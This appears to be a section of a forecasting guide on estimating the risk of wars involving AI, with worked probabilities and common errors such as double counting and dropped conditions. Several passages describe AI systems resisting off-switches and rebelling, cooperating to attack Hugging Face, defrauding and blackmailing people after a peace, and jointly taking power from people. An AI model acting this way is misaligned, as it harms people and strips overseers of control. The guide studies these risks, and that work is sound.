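The overall probability should be an average of the low, middle and high columns, weighted by how likely each is, rather than the middle result alone. If a forecaster gives the low and high columns a 25% chance each and the middle column 50%, the average is about 19%. That is three times the middle result, because the high result is much further from the middle than the low result is. Someone who doubts that all four inputs could be high together should give the high column less weight. But the inputs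 may well rise together, since hostile relations would produce more crises and make them harder to contain.

The base-rate method gave 8.6% with a factor of 1.5. This is close to 6.1%, but the agreement means little because the 8.6% is for wars between states as deadly as the Second World War, whatever their cause, while the 6.1% is for conflicts that AI helps to cause, including much smaller ones.

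### Common errors

#### Putting two kinds of war into one number

Conflict among AI systems has different causes from conflict between AI systems and people, so evidence about one can distort a forecast of the other. For example, it is a mistake to base an estimate of war between rival AIs on Barnett's 10% or on arguments about off-switches and rebellion, which concern conflict with people. It is also a mistake to raise that estimate sharply after an event like the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents cooperated with each other.

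Estimating the chances of AI–AI war and AI–human war separately and then combining them is safer. If the chance of AI–AI war is 6% and the chance of AI–human war is 5%, the chance of at least one is between 6% and 11%, depending on how likely they are to happen together.

#### Counting one driver twice

Kempkey and colleagues warn that their arguments about arms races and terrorism both include the spread of AI capabilities. Treating the two as independent risks would count the same trend twice.

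In the worked estimate, suppose a forecaster believes that faster decisions make deadly conflict 1.5 times as likely in each crisis. Applying this factor once raises the middle result from 6.1% to 9.0%. Applying it to both f and u counts the effect twice and raises the result to 13.2%. If speed affects both steps, the two factors must multiply to 1.5. To check for double counting, the forecaster can imagine that the driver disappears and see how many inputs change. If several do, their combined change may be larger than intended.

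#### Treating linked steps as independent

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each is estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose relations between AI actors are equally likely to be tense or calm. In the tense case f is 25% and u is 35%, and in the calm case both are 5%, so the averages are 15% and 20%, as in the middle column. Because violence is more likely when relations are tense, the chance of failing to contain it once it occurs is 30%. The risk per crisis is therefore 4.5%, rather than the 3% obtained by multiplying the averages, and the total rises to about 9%.

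Links between steps can also lower the risk. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that the more deeply a great power becomes involved in a proxy war, the more it may do to keep its role deniable, which makes direct confrontation less likely. A forecaster who would not change the estimates for later steps after learning that the earlier ones had happened is ignoring these links.

#### Dropping the condition

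The 8.7% in the middle case applies only if the world stays multipolar, and the 6.1% applies only if there is a slow takeoff. If the chance of a slow takeoff is 60%, this route adds 3.7 percentage points to the overall risk. Mistakes usually happen when someone quotes a number like these without its condition. For example, a reader who took the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett to mean that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential war would be leaving out its main assumption.

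#### Reading a peaceful handover as safety

War can be unlikely even when people are likely to lose everything, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. One of Barnett's critics considers a less dramatic outcome likely, in which people agree to a peace with AI systems that can't reliably commit to keeping it, and then gradually lose their property to fraud, blackmail and theft.

This error appears when a forecast counts every future without a war as a good one. Suppose the chance of a deadly conflict is 6%, and people peacefully lose control in a tenth of the remaining futures. That loss of control adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of a bad outcome, more than the conflict does. Better cooperation between AI systems would lower f and u in the worked estimate, but could also help them jointly take power from people.
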